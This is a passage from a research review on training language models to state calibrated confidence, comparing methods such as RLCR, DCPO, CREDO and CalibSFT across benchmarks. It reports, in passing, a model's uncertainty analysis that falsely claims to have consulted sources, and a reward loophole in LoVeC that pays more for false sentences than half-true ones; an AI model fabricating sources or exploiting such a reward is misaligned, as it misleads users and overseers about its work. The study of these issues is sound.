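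Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, ran the missing comparison for a related method. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and, separately, on code. The model writes an answer and an analysis but no confidence number. Its confidence is the relative probability of two reserved tokens at the end of the response. They train this probability directly towards a mix of the answer's correctness and the group's success rate.

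When Fan and colleagues trained the model on mathematics without the analysis, ECE was 0.096, compared with 0.094 for the full method. AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.902, and accuracy fell from 75.3% to 70.9%. On code, ECE was 0.048 without the analysis and 0.052 with it. They describe calibration as largely unaffected. This is right for the level of confidence, but the drop in AUROC may be real.

The loss of accuracy is odd, since the model writes the analysis after the answer and so can't use it to improve the answer at test time. Any benefit must have come through training, because the same weights produce both the answer and the analysis. A further run supports this explanation: when the model still wrote an analysis but received no reward for its quality, accuracy in mathematics fell to about 70%, as low as with no analysis. These are single runs with one random seed, and Fan and colleagues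 report the ablation only for the training domains, so the ablation doesn't show whether an analysis helps calibration transfer.

### What the analyses contain

The model writes an uncertainty analysis from the question and its own solution, so the analysis adds no new facts about the question. It can still help by giving the model more computation and putting into words something that would otherwise be hard to extract.

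The RLCR model's answer about the 2018 Jerlov Award, the oceanography prize mentioned earlier, shows how uneven these analyses can be. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it would need to look up the winner, but it gave a name anyway. Its analysis began by claiming that the Oceanography Society's website and other reliable sources do not list the winner, although the model had consulted none of them. It then speculated that nobody received the award that year. Finally, it noted that the person it had named was not well known in the field and gave a confidence of 0.25. The low confidence and the last remark were sensible, but the rest of the analysis was invention or guesswork. The model had also acknowledged before answering that it didn't know the winner, so it could have reached a low number without any analysis.

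ECE on mathematics fell under plain RLCR even though the model's analyses there were generic, so a model evidently doesn't need a good analysis to learn roughly how confident to be. It may need one to learn to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, since AUROC on mathematics was higher after the warm-up with written analyses.

Damani and colleagues tested whether the analyses contain usable information by training two kinds of classifier to predict whether an answer was right. One was given the correctness-only model's outputs, which contain no analysis, and the other was given RLCR's outputs with the stated confidence removed. They used Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and tested the classifiers on the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. At the two smaller sizes, the classifier given analyses had a better Brier score and ECE. At 7 billion parameters,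 there was little difference.

Damani and colleagues conclude that a large classifier can infer from the solution alone what a small one needs stated explicitly. That is plausible for these questions, where the main clue is often that a paragraph is missing. A small model may have trouble detecting that none of eight paragraphs gives an actor's nationality, but it can easily use a sentence that states this.

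Another possible explanation is that the small classifiers copy the judgement of the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the analysis, since that judgement can remain in the text after the confidence number is removed. The analysis of the actor question ends by calling the confidence "relatively low", and one of the published mathematics analyses contains the figure 0.6. The two kinds of classifier also read solutions from different models, and RLCR may have changed the solutions as well as adding an analysis. Training both on RLCR's outputs, with the analysis deleted for one of them, would have better isolated the effect of the analysis. The 7-billion-parameter result matters most for RLCR, whose own model is that size, and it gives no sign that the analysis adds anything in-domain.

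Damani and colleagues sampled 16 analyses of the same solution. The stated confidence usually varied little between analyses, and less than it did across new solutions.

Averaging the confidences from several analyses of the same answer improved the Brier score only modestly, because averaging removes only the variance among them. For a fixed answer, the average squared error of single confidences equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. If the confidences have a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging any number of them can improve the Brier score by at most 0.01.

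So the solution largely determines the stated confidence. This could be because the same flaw appears in all 16 analyses of a flawed solution, or because the model's confidence is already fixed before it writes any of them.

### Thinking about the question

Damani and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) in support of reasoning about uncertainty, but that paper's finding is more specific. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models, trained to think at length before answering, with ordinary versions built on the same four base models of about 32 billion parameters. None of the models had been trained with a confidence reward. The researchers told each model to solve the question, reason about its confidence and then choose one of ten confidence ranges.

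The reasoning models were better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. (The published results for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on every dataset. This looks like a copying error, so the count may cover only five models.) Higher accuracy doesn't explain the gap. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time and its non-reasoning counterpart 64%, yet GLM-Z1 had the lower ECE (0.21 against 0.25) and the higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

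To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut off each chain of thought at every tenth of its length and made the model answer at that point. In one example, the model always answered with the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes, but its confidence rose when it recalled another supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again after it ruled him out. On TriviaQA, GLM-Z1's AUROC rose by about 0.026 with each tenth of the chain, and its ECE fell by 0.016. The ordinary models mostly showed no trend, and some got worse.

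They then edited the chains of thought of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked it again for its confidence. They used GPT-4.1 to make the edits for the rows on hedging words and on alternatives and backtracking.

| Chain of thought | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
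| Without hedging words | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain of thought | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the passage about confidence, the closest thing here to RLCR's analysis, had little effect. AUROC fell by 0.02 or 0.03, and ECE moved in opposite directions on the two datasets. Removing the alternatives and backtracking did far more damage, leaving ECE about as bad as with no chain of thought. This model's calibration came mainly from thinking about the question.

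Ordinary models can learn slow, self-correcting reasoning from examples in a prompt. When Yoon and colleagues showed GLM-4 three such examples, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Two other models also improved on both measures, though their ECE fell by much less.

These results conflict with RLCR's less than they first appear to. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's reasoning, answer and confidence together take only about 113 tokens, which leaves little room to consider alternatives before answering. The model may consider them in the analysis instead, and RLCR's prompt for factual questions explicitly calls for other approaches that might lead to a different answer. A model that has already considered alternatives would gain less from a separate analysis. That would also fit Fan and colleagues' result, since Qwen3-8B is built to reason at length.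 If this is right, the analysis should help most when a model reasons only briefly before answering.

### Does the text determine the stated number?

The doubts a model writes down do influence what it writes next. When Yoon and colleagues removed the hedging words from a model's reasoning and left the rest almost unchanged, the model became overconfident. Its confidence was almost always around 65% or 95%, and its ECE on TriviaQA more than doubled. AUROC rose, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to the model using only two values. That explanation is doubtful, because merging confidence values creates ties and normally lowers AUROC. It is more likely that some of the hedges were attached to correct answers.

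An experiment with inserted doubts supports the same conclusion. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) cut off four models' solutions just after a mistaken step, added a tag with a confidence such as 10% or 50%, and let the models continue. Across 21,200 continuations, the tags steered what the models wrote next. But the models' own confidence at that point rarely reflected the mistake, which suggests that they seldom express doubt where it is warranted. This sensitivity to nearby text may also explain why Lee and Lee's extra confidence in the reasoning lowered the confidence in the answer.

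Prompt instructions also affect confidence estimates. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that models acting as judges were best calibrated when the prompt let them express doubt in their reasoning. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* found that, when judges read identical reasoning, how well they separated right answers from wrong ones depended on how the prompt asked for a confidence. Since the judges had the same information, the way a model works through it must make some difference.

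The best evidence that the analysis is partly superfluous comes from models' internal activations. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied when a model forms the confidence it later states. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA and told it to give a confidence without any reasoning. By altering activations at single positions, they found that a confidence already exists at the line break just after the answer, before the model has to state one. Copying the activations at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, though the question and answer stayed the same.

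They also blocked the flow of information between positions. When the model could not attend to the question and answer while stating its confidence, its output changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. When it could not attend to the line break, its output changed in about 21%. The model seems to retrieve a judgement it has already made. That judgement reflects more than the probability of the answer's words, since the activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence and word probabilities explained only 10%.

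This means an RLCR model probably already has a confidence when it starts writing its analysis. The analysis could then justify that confidence, which would explain why the number changes so little between analyses and why an analysis with invented claims can end in a sensible number. But Gemma wrote no analysis, and none of these models was trained with a confidence reward. In Magistral, a reasoning model, Kumaran and colleagues found that the reasoning text also carried confidence information, so disrupting the position after the answer had no visible effect. An RLCR model could likewise draw on both its initial judgement and its analysis.

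Training may mostly improve how a model reports such a judgement. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that calibration training mainly sharpened the link between existing internal signals and stated confidence in the model's late layers, rather than simply lowering confidence everywhere. However, these signals need not track correctness closely. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence follows a model's later commitment to its answer more closely than the answer's correctness, even in reasoning models.

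The analysis seems to be a secondary cause of RLCR's calibration. Without it, the RLCR model keeps most of the improvement in its level of confidence but loses its small advantage, on unseen datasets, over giving every answer the same confidence. A better test would replace the analysis with one written for a different answer to the same question and check whether the confidence follows the analysis or the answer.

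### A confidence target that moves

As a model's accuracy rises during RLCR training, a confidence that was right early on becomes too low. Damani and colleagues suggest that having to keep adjusting its confidence might make the model's calibration more robust. In their calibration-only run, the answers were fixed, so the right confidence for each answer didn't change. That run's confidence scores ranked answers in unseen domains much less well than RLCR's did, which seems to support the suggestion, but the correctness-only training that came before the run may explain the result instead.

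The repeats with other base models are a better check, because the target moved by very different amounts. During RLCR training, OLMo-2's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 16.4% to 61.3%, while Qwen3-8B's rose only from 61.1% to 61.8%. If a moving target helped calibration transfer, it should have transferred much better with OLMo-2. But AUROC on the unseen datasets rose by 0.09 with OLMo-2 and by 0.12 with Qwen3-8B, which also ended with the lower ECE. The comparison doesn't support this idea, though the two models differ in many other ways and accuracy may have moved more on the training questions with missing paragraphs.

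Rewarding Doubt is further evidence against the idea that reasoning about confidence helps calibration transfer. It also trains on fixed answers. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it ranked unseen answers better than RLCR did with all three base models, though the test setup put RLCR at some disadvantage.

### One model that solves and judges

A model that judges its own answer can use the internal representations it built while solving the question, whereas a separate classifier has only the text. This would explain why, after HotpotQA training, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.68 on the unseen datasets, while the two separate classifiers had 0.58 and 0.60.

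The classifiers also wrote no analysis, however, so the fairer comparison is with RLCR when it writes none either. Its ECE on the unseen datasets was then 0.26 and its Brier score 0.26. The better of the two classifiers had 0.24 and 0.27. Without its analysis, the single model did about as well as a second model of the same size that had never solved anything. (It may have been at a disadvantage, since it had not trained in that format.)

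Access to the solver's representations is not enough. The linear probe used them directly from the final layer of the correctness-only model, and its AUROC on the unseen datasets was only 0.53. However, a linear probe is a crude method, and another layer might have given better results.

Kumaran and colleagues' results also make the shared network look less important. They altered Gemma's activations at the position from which it starts to produce its answer, without affecting the confidence it later stated. Gemma formed its judgement only once the answer was in the text, and did so in the same way when they supplied the answer in the prompt. A different model could in principle read and judge the same answer. Having RLCR models judge each other's solutions would show how much is lost when the judge is not the solver.

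## Long reasoning traces and confidence values that bunch together

The HotpotQA-trained RLCR model writes about 300 tokens per response, including its confidence. Current reasoning models often write thousands, and they tend to write more on harder problems. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how extra reasoning affects stated confidence. They ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two commercial models from early 2025, at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five sets of questions. They prompted the models without training them on confidence.

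On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, but the effect depended on whether the reasoning helped find the answer. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort, and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, where a model mostly either knows the fact or doesn't, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose much more.

Mei and colleagues also looked at questions the models got wrong at every level of effort. Every answer in this group is wrong, so ECE equals average confidence. With more reasoning, average confidence rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Confidence in right answers may have risen just as much, leaving the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers unchanged, but we can't tell without an AUROC.

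Using reasoning to check answers also had mixed effects. When a fresh copy of the model read the original reasoning and looked for flaws, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 became better calibrated, but Claude became more overconfident.

### Trace length as a sign of error

A model that states its confidence last can take the length of its reasoning into account. Devic and colleagues proposed in 2025 that this trace length is itself a signal of uncertainty, and later measurements support this. In *U-Space* (2026), the median trace on four benchmarks was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, though the two distributions overlapped a lot. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that length alone had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 on MATH-500 in eight models. The average was almost the same for reasoning models (0.872) and ordinary ones (0.878).

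If a model bases its confidence on the length of its reasoning, that confidence could be badly wrong in domains where the typical length is different. Suppose a model trained on mathematics has learned to state 0.9 after 1,000 tokens, 0.5 after 2,000 and 0.1 after 3,000, which is a straight line in log-odds. If it extends that line, it will state 0.98 after 200 tokens and practically 0 after 6,000. It would then be nearly certain of an invented answer to an obscure factual question, because such questions take little reasoning. On problems that all need 6,000 tokens or more, it would state 0.00 every time, so its confidence would no longer rank the answers by how likely they are to be correct.

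This would fit the overconfidence of maths-trained models on SimpleQA, but none of the experiments here tests whether confidence-trained models use length in this way. The evidence that length transfers poorly as a signal is stronger. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, when length was fitted on one benchmark and applied to another, its performance fell by 0.079 to 0.220 across all eight models, and it transferred worst of the signals studied. *U-Space* describes an experiment that lengthened traces without adding useful information or changing the question or answer. Uncertainty estimates computed from the traces still changed, rising for some estimators and falling for others.

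Limits on response length are another problem, because a response that reaches the limit stops before it states a confidence. Training therefore gives no feedback on confidences stated after longer reasoning. The three 2026 studies below used limits of between 3,000 and 8,192 tokens.

### Harder problems in the same subject

GRPO scores each response as a whole, so an update against a wrong answer can also discourage the low confidence stated with it. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), separates reasoning from confidence. It scores the reasoning and answer for correctness, and the confidence for its distance from a target halfway between the response's own correctness (0 or 1) and the share of correct responses in its group.

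For example, if six of eight responses are right, the target is 0.875 for the right ones and 0.375 for the wrong ones. Like the entropy reward of Jenane and colleagues, the score uses the absolute distance. If a model can't distinguish the right responses from the wrong ones, it therefore scores best by stating the median target, 0.875, even though its chance of being right is 0.75.

Ma and colleagues justify the separation with a proof that, in an overconfident model, improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration. The proof treats accuracy as fixed inside the calibration error, but an overconfident model also becomes better calibrated by getting more answers right. If the proof included this effect and used a squared error, the two goals would conflict only when the covariance of confidence with correctness exceeded the variance of correctness. That can't happen in a model that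 states almost the same confidence every time. Separate scores may still help in practice, but the proof is weak support for them.

They trained Qwen3-8B, with its long thinking mode switched off, on DeepScaleR, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The trained model's responses averaged about 1,300 tokens. The five test sets ranged from MATH-500 to AIME, a much harder American competition, and the table shows three of them.

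| Test set | Correct, DCPO | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, RLCR | ECE, DCPO | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 0.105 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| AIME 2024 | 41.6% | 0.515 | 0.224 | 0.188 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 0.593 | 0.134 | 0.130 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

These ECEs imply that DCPO's average confidence was at least 0.85 on MATH-500 and at most 0.41 on AIME 2025, so it fell by at least 0.44 while accuracy fell by 0.62. DCPO's confidence adjusted much better here than RLCR's did between factual datasets. But RLCR adjusted about as well on these same problems, so the improvement doesn't depend on separating the two scores.

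Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the AUROC figures are very uncertain. In addition, the reported overconfidence part of DCPO's calibration error on AIME 2024 (0.212) is larger than its total ECE (0.188), which is impossible under the stated definitions. Small differences between methods therefore mean little.

Good calibration on easier problems may not carry over to harder ones. A DCPO variant whose target was only the group's share of correct responses had an ECE of 0.038 on MATH-500, better than standard DCPO, but 0.433 on the harder AIME 2025.

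Confidence doesn't always follow difficulty, even within quantitative subjects. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on DeepScaleR. The model's accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower than on MATH-500 when it was tested on MinervaMath, a set of undergraduate problems in mathematics and science, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. AUROC was 0.62 on MinervaMath and above 0.9 on AIME 2024 and 2026. Perhaps AIME problems lead to long, halting solutions that reveal how hard the problems are, while wrong solutions to MinervaMath problems look routine. This explanation is a guess, since neither study breaks its results down by length.

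DCPO does not test its models on new domains. The maths-trained models answered only mathematics problems, and separately trained code models answered only programming problems. The harder problems probably drew longer solutions, so these tests cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

### Why the same few values persist

Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training question from Qwen3-8B and two other open models. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers mostly had one of a few high values. After RLCR training, the three most common values still accounted for 68% of responses on mathematics and 66% on unseen datasets. This bunching is not inevitable, since RLCR's confidences covered the whole range in the original HotpotQA experiment.

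They explain its persistence by how reinforcement learning updates a model. The push towards a particular confidence value is proportional to

(how often the model states it) × (its average reward − the model's overall average reward)

Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.5, and the model states 0.95 in 98% of its responses and 0.5 in the other 2%. Stating 0.5 earns about 0.2 more reward on average, but it happens so rarely that the push towards it is only 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.051, about thirteen times as strong. In a group of eight responses, there is an 85% chance that none states 0.5.

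The argument shows that learning is slow, not that it is impossible. It also assumes that each confidence value is a separate choice, whereas in a real network an update to one value can affect nearby values. But it explains how a model can remain far from the reward's optimum after a few hundred training steps, even when that optimum is correct.

Fan and colleagues found the same bunching in their own runs of correctness-only training, RLCR and DCPO. On programming problems, about half of the DCPO model's answers shared its highest confidence value, so a user could not use confidence to pick out the best fifth of answers. Ma and colleagues had described DCPO's confidences as balanced and continuous, but their histogram has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes rare values look much more common than they are.

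### Spreading out the values before training

Wang and colleagues added a fine-tuning stage, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each of about 37,000 DeepScaleR questions and replaced each response's stated confidence with a target halfway between its correctness and the question's success rate. They then kept 349 examples of each of 100 target values, so that the targets covered the range evenly. The model learns confidence from all these examples but reasoning only from those with correct responses. Sampling took about 147 GPU-hours, slightly more than a full RLCR run, though several runs can reuse the same responses.

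The in-domain results below are averages over eight mathematics sets. The unseen results cover eight others, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension.

| Training | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Unseen ECE | Unseen Brier score | Unseen AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
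| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

On the unseen datasets, plain RLCR's Brier score of 0.31 is about what the model would get by always stating a confidence of roughly 0.71, its accuracy on held-out DeepScaleR problems. Running CalibSFT first lowers the score to 0.23, better than the 0.25 from the best constant confidence. Repeating the RLCR comparison with three random seeds gave nearly the same result, so this is one of the better-supported improvements in transfer. Most of the improvement comes from a better overall level of confidence, not from better separation of correct and incorrect answers, since AUROC rose by only 0.02 for RLCR and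 by 0.04 or 0.05 for the other two methods.

CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC on unseen datasets from 0.66 to 0.61, although it raised AUROC on mathematics. The wider range of confidence values improved discrimination on new subjects only after reinforcement learning.

The model was still far too confident about obscure facts. On three sets of short factual questions that it answered correctly 21% to 25% of the time, ECE after CalibSFT and RLCR was between 0.31 and 0.36. On DROP, a reading-comprehension set where accuracy was above 80%, plain DCPO had an ECE of 0.02, but this low value was a coincidence. Adding CalibSFT raised ECE to 0.14 but also raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.76.

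Wang and colleagues also varied how many tokens the RLCR models could write on AIME 2026. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, somewhat above the training limit of 8,192, ECE was 0.227 for plain RLCR and 0.110 with CalibSFT. These values are close to those in the main test (0.232 and 0.120), so there is no sign that the slightly larger budget harmed calibration. But a larger budget only allows longer reasoning, so the test doesn't show what happens on problems that require several times as much.

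### Reading a probability instead of a written number

CREDO, the method of Fan and colleagues, reads the confidence from two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. If z is the score that the model gives each token, the confidence is

c = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_high − z_low))

This readout is differentiable, so a small change in the model's weights produces a small, computable change in c. Training can therefore move c directly towards its target on every response, without waiting for the model to generate a better number. But the update contains the factor c(1 − c), so a readout that starts close to 0 or 1 will also move slowly at first.

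CREDO also uses the readout to improve answers. During training, it gives more weight to responses whose outcomes differ from what the confidence predicted, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes.

Fan and colleagues used 9,500 DeepScaleR problems for the mathematics models and 9,500 programming problems for the code models, with three random seeds for each. They then tested each model on both subjects. The mathematics tests ranged from MATH-500 to AIME, and the code tests from short functions to contest problems.

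| Method | Maths ECE, maths-trained | Maths ECE, code-trained | Code ECE, code-trained | Code ECE, maths-trained | Maths AUROC, maths-trained | Maths AUROC, code-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| RLCR | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| DCPO | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| CREDO | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

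CREDO had the lowest ECE in both transfer directions. Code-trained models were almost as well calibrated on mathematics as maths-trained ones, except after correctness-only training. Calibration transferred less well from mathematics to code, where RLCR's ECE was three times as high as after code training and CREDO's was roughly twice as high.

The code-trained CREDO model also adjusted its confidence to difficulty in mathematics, averaging at least 0.78 on MATH-500 and at most 0.41 on the harder AIME 2025. But results varied a great deal between seeds. Its ECE on MATH-500 was 0.109 with a standard deviation of 0.086, so a single run could have looked excellent or poor.

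DCPO transferred worse than RLCR in both directions here, and slightly worse on the unseen datasets in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Its advantage over RLCR in the original mathematics tests therefore didn't carry over to new subjects in either set of experiments.

Mathematics and programming differ in subject and answer format, but the change is limited because both require step-by-step work and the response limits were similar (8,192 and 6,144 tokens). The experiment does not test factual recall or vary length in a controlled way.

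### What bunching costs

Bunched values can hurt discrimination by creating ties. Fan and colleagues measured this loss without retraining the models, by replacing each written confidence value with an average over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. For models trained on code and tested on mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83 after correctness-only training, from 0.76 to 0.84 after DCPO, and from 0.82 to 0.83 after RLCR.

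A model with no confidence training thus came close to CREDO's 0.86 on an unseen subject. Its digit probabilities already held much of the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, but this information was lost when the model wrote a single number. Reading confidence from digit probabilities may help less on factual questions. When Wang and colleagues did something similar with their RLCR model, AUROC on their unseen datasets rose only from 0.694 to 0.697.

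The averaging improved the level much less. On mathematics, the correctness-only model's ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.31, and RLCR's stayed at 0.17. A poor level seems to come more from where the confidence values lie than from how few distinct values there are.

Three other comparisons support the same conclusion. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Rewarding Doubt used fewer distinct values than RLCR on unseen datasets but had a lower ECE. RLCR's unseen ECE was also lower when the model could choose only "low", "medium" or "high" (0.24) than when it stated a two-decimal probability (0.33). Wang and colleagues scored "high" as 0.75, which limits how overconfident the model can be. AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.64, as expected with only three values. When Fan and colleagues kept CREDO's continuous readout but trained it only through a reward, its ECE on mathematics was 0.26 instead of 0.09.

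CalibSFT's better transfer is weak evidence that a wider spread of values improves transfer, because the fine-tuning also shows the model many examples of low confidence and how often it solves each question. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one model without balancing the targets, which left it with the equivalent of about three equally common values instead of thirty. On mathematics, before reinforcement learning, its AUROC was slightly higher than the balanced model's (0.82 against 0.80) and its ECE was slightly worse (0.16 against 0.14). Running RLCR from both models and testing them on unseen subjects would show whether the wider spread itself improves transfer.

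## Transfer to long text and tool use

In nearly every experiment so far, the model gave a short answer with one confidence score. A paragraph about a person contains many separate claims, and an agent that searches the web or runs code takes several steps before it answers. If calibration looks worse on these tasks, the cause may be the model's confidence, the judge that decides what counts as correct, or the format in which the model has to respond.

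### Errors that belong to the judge or the format

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If a model states 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, the judge accepts 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 81.5% of those answers, so the model looks overconfident by 0.085. If it states 0.1 and is right 10% of the time, the judge accepts 13.5%, so the model looks underconfident by 0.035. The judge's errors also lower measured discrimination. If half the answers are right, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.76.

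These figures assume random mistakes. Real judges also make systematic ones, such as rejecting unusual wording, and a model can learn to expect them. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their experiments, since noise in judging correctness may affect the confidences.

Formatting errors can have similar effects, as the stray numbers in the answer field did after maths training. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on difficult maths problems, it often broke the required format, which lowered its accuracy and distorted its measured calibration.

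### A confidence for every sentence

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It to write a paragraph about a named entity and put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. The training entities came from WildHallu, a collection of things people asked chatbots about.

A second language model reads each sentence alongside retrieved evidence and rates its factuality from 0 (entirely false) to 10 (entirely correct). A sentence with a correct birthplace and a wrong birth year might get a 5. With f as this rating and q as the stated confidence, both divided by ten, the core of the reward is

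R = 1 + [f log q + (1 − f) log(1 − q)] ÷ a constant

averaged over the sentences. For a fully true or fully false sentence, this is the logarithmic score of Rewarding Doubt. For a half-true one, the best confidence is 0.5. The number therefore no longer means quite what it did before, because 0.5 can describe a sentence that the model knows to be half right or one that is either right or wrong with equal chance.

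The published code also stretches the reward and adds a small bonus for factuality. With its constants, a true sentence tagged 10 earns 33.1, a false one tagged 0 earns 31.6, and a half-true one tagged 5 earns 27.7. The model can therefore earn more by writing a false sentence than a half-true one, which resembles the loophole Tan and colleagues describe. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the model exploited this. On WildHallu, Llama's average factuality was 0.72 before training and 0.73 after, and its paragraphs stayed about the same length.

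Both models often failed to write the tags correctly, so Zhang and colleagues first gave them supervised fine-tuning on tagged paragraphs. They then continued training with more supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, or direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO taught the model to prefer the judge's ratings to random ones.

### New entities and short questions

They tested the models on two unseen sets: Bios, which covers people, and PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies. In the test shown below, each model added confidences to a fixed text, so differences between methods come from the confidences rather than the text. The error is a version of ECE for graded ratings. The rank correlation between confidence and factuality replaces AUROC, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. LUQ, the strongest earlier method, samples several responses and checks how far they agree.

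| Model and method | Error, WildHallu | Error, Bios | Error, PopQA | Correlation, WildHallu | Correlation, Bios | Correlation, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.060 | 0.241 | 0.237 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, LUQ | 0.215 | 0.295 | 0.232 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama, fine-tuning only | 0.152 | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.062 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
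| Llama, DPO | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.017 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Gemma, untrained | 0.263 | 0.288 | 0.277 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Gemma, LUQ | 0.163 | 0.155 | 0.151 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Gemma, fine-tuning only | 0.122 | 0.251 | 0.326 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Gemma, GRPO | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.181 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Gemma, DPO | 0.013 | 0.073 | 0.132 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

With Llama, both the confidence level and the ranking transferred well. The untrained model probably stated nearly the same confidence for every sentence, since its correlations are close to zero. If so, its errors imply that the text was about 0.18 less factual on the unseen sets than on WildHallu, and the GRPO model lowered its confidence by most of that amount. On the same assumption, the best constant confidence for each dataset would have a Brier score of about 0.15 on Bios and 0.16 on PopQA, while GRPO scored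 0.085 and 0.113. GRPO transferred better here than RLCR did on most unseen short-answer sets, but the shift was also milder because the task was still to describe an entity.

With Gemma, the level transferred less well. GRPO's error tripled from WildHallu to PopQA, where it was higher than LUQ's. GRPO ranked sentences better on the unseen sets than on the training set, but so did LUQ, which involves no training, so the sentences in those sets are probably easier to rank. Fine-tuning alone barely improved the level on unseen sets and made it worse on PopQA with both models.

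Zhang and colleagues also tested Llama on the short questions of TriviaQA. ECE was 0.063 after GRPO and 0.069 after DPO, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.71. Fine-tuning alone had the lowest ECE, 0.020, but an AUROC of only 0.56, so its confidence was about right on average but barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Zhang and colleagues describe their models as approaching Rewarding Doubt, which trained directly on TriviaQA. This is fair for ECE, but Rewarding Doubt had a much higher AUROC, 0.86. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, a benchmark of uncertainty in long text, likewise report gaps between how models express uncertainty in short and long answers.

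The comparison is also hard to interpret because the untrained Llama's accuracy is unknown. Its ECE is 0.693 and its AUROC is 0.50. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, as that AUROC suggests, ECE can't exceed the larger of the accuracy and the error rate, so accuracy must have been below 31% or above 69%. Bani-Harouni and colleagues measured 63% with the same base model, so the two groups must have prompted or graded it differently. The trained models lowered their confidence a great deal for short questions if accuracy was near 30%, but hardly needed to change it if accuracy was above 69%.

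### How much of LoVeC's error is the model's?

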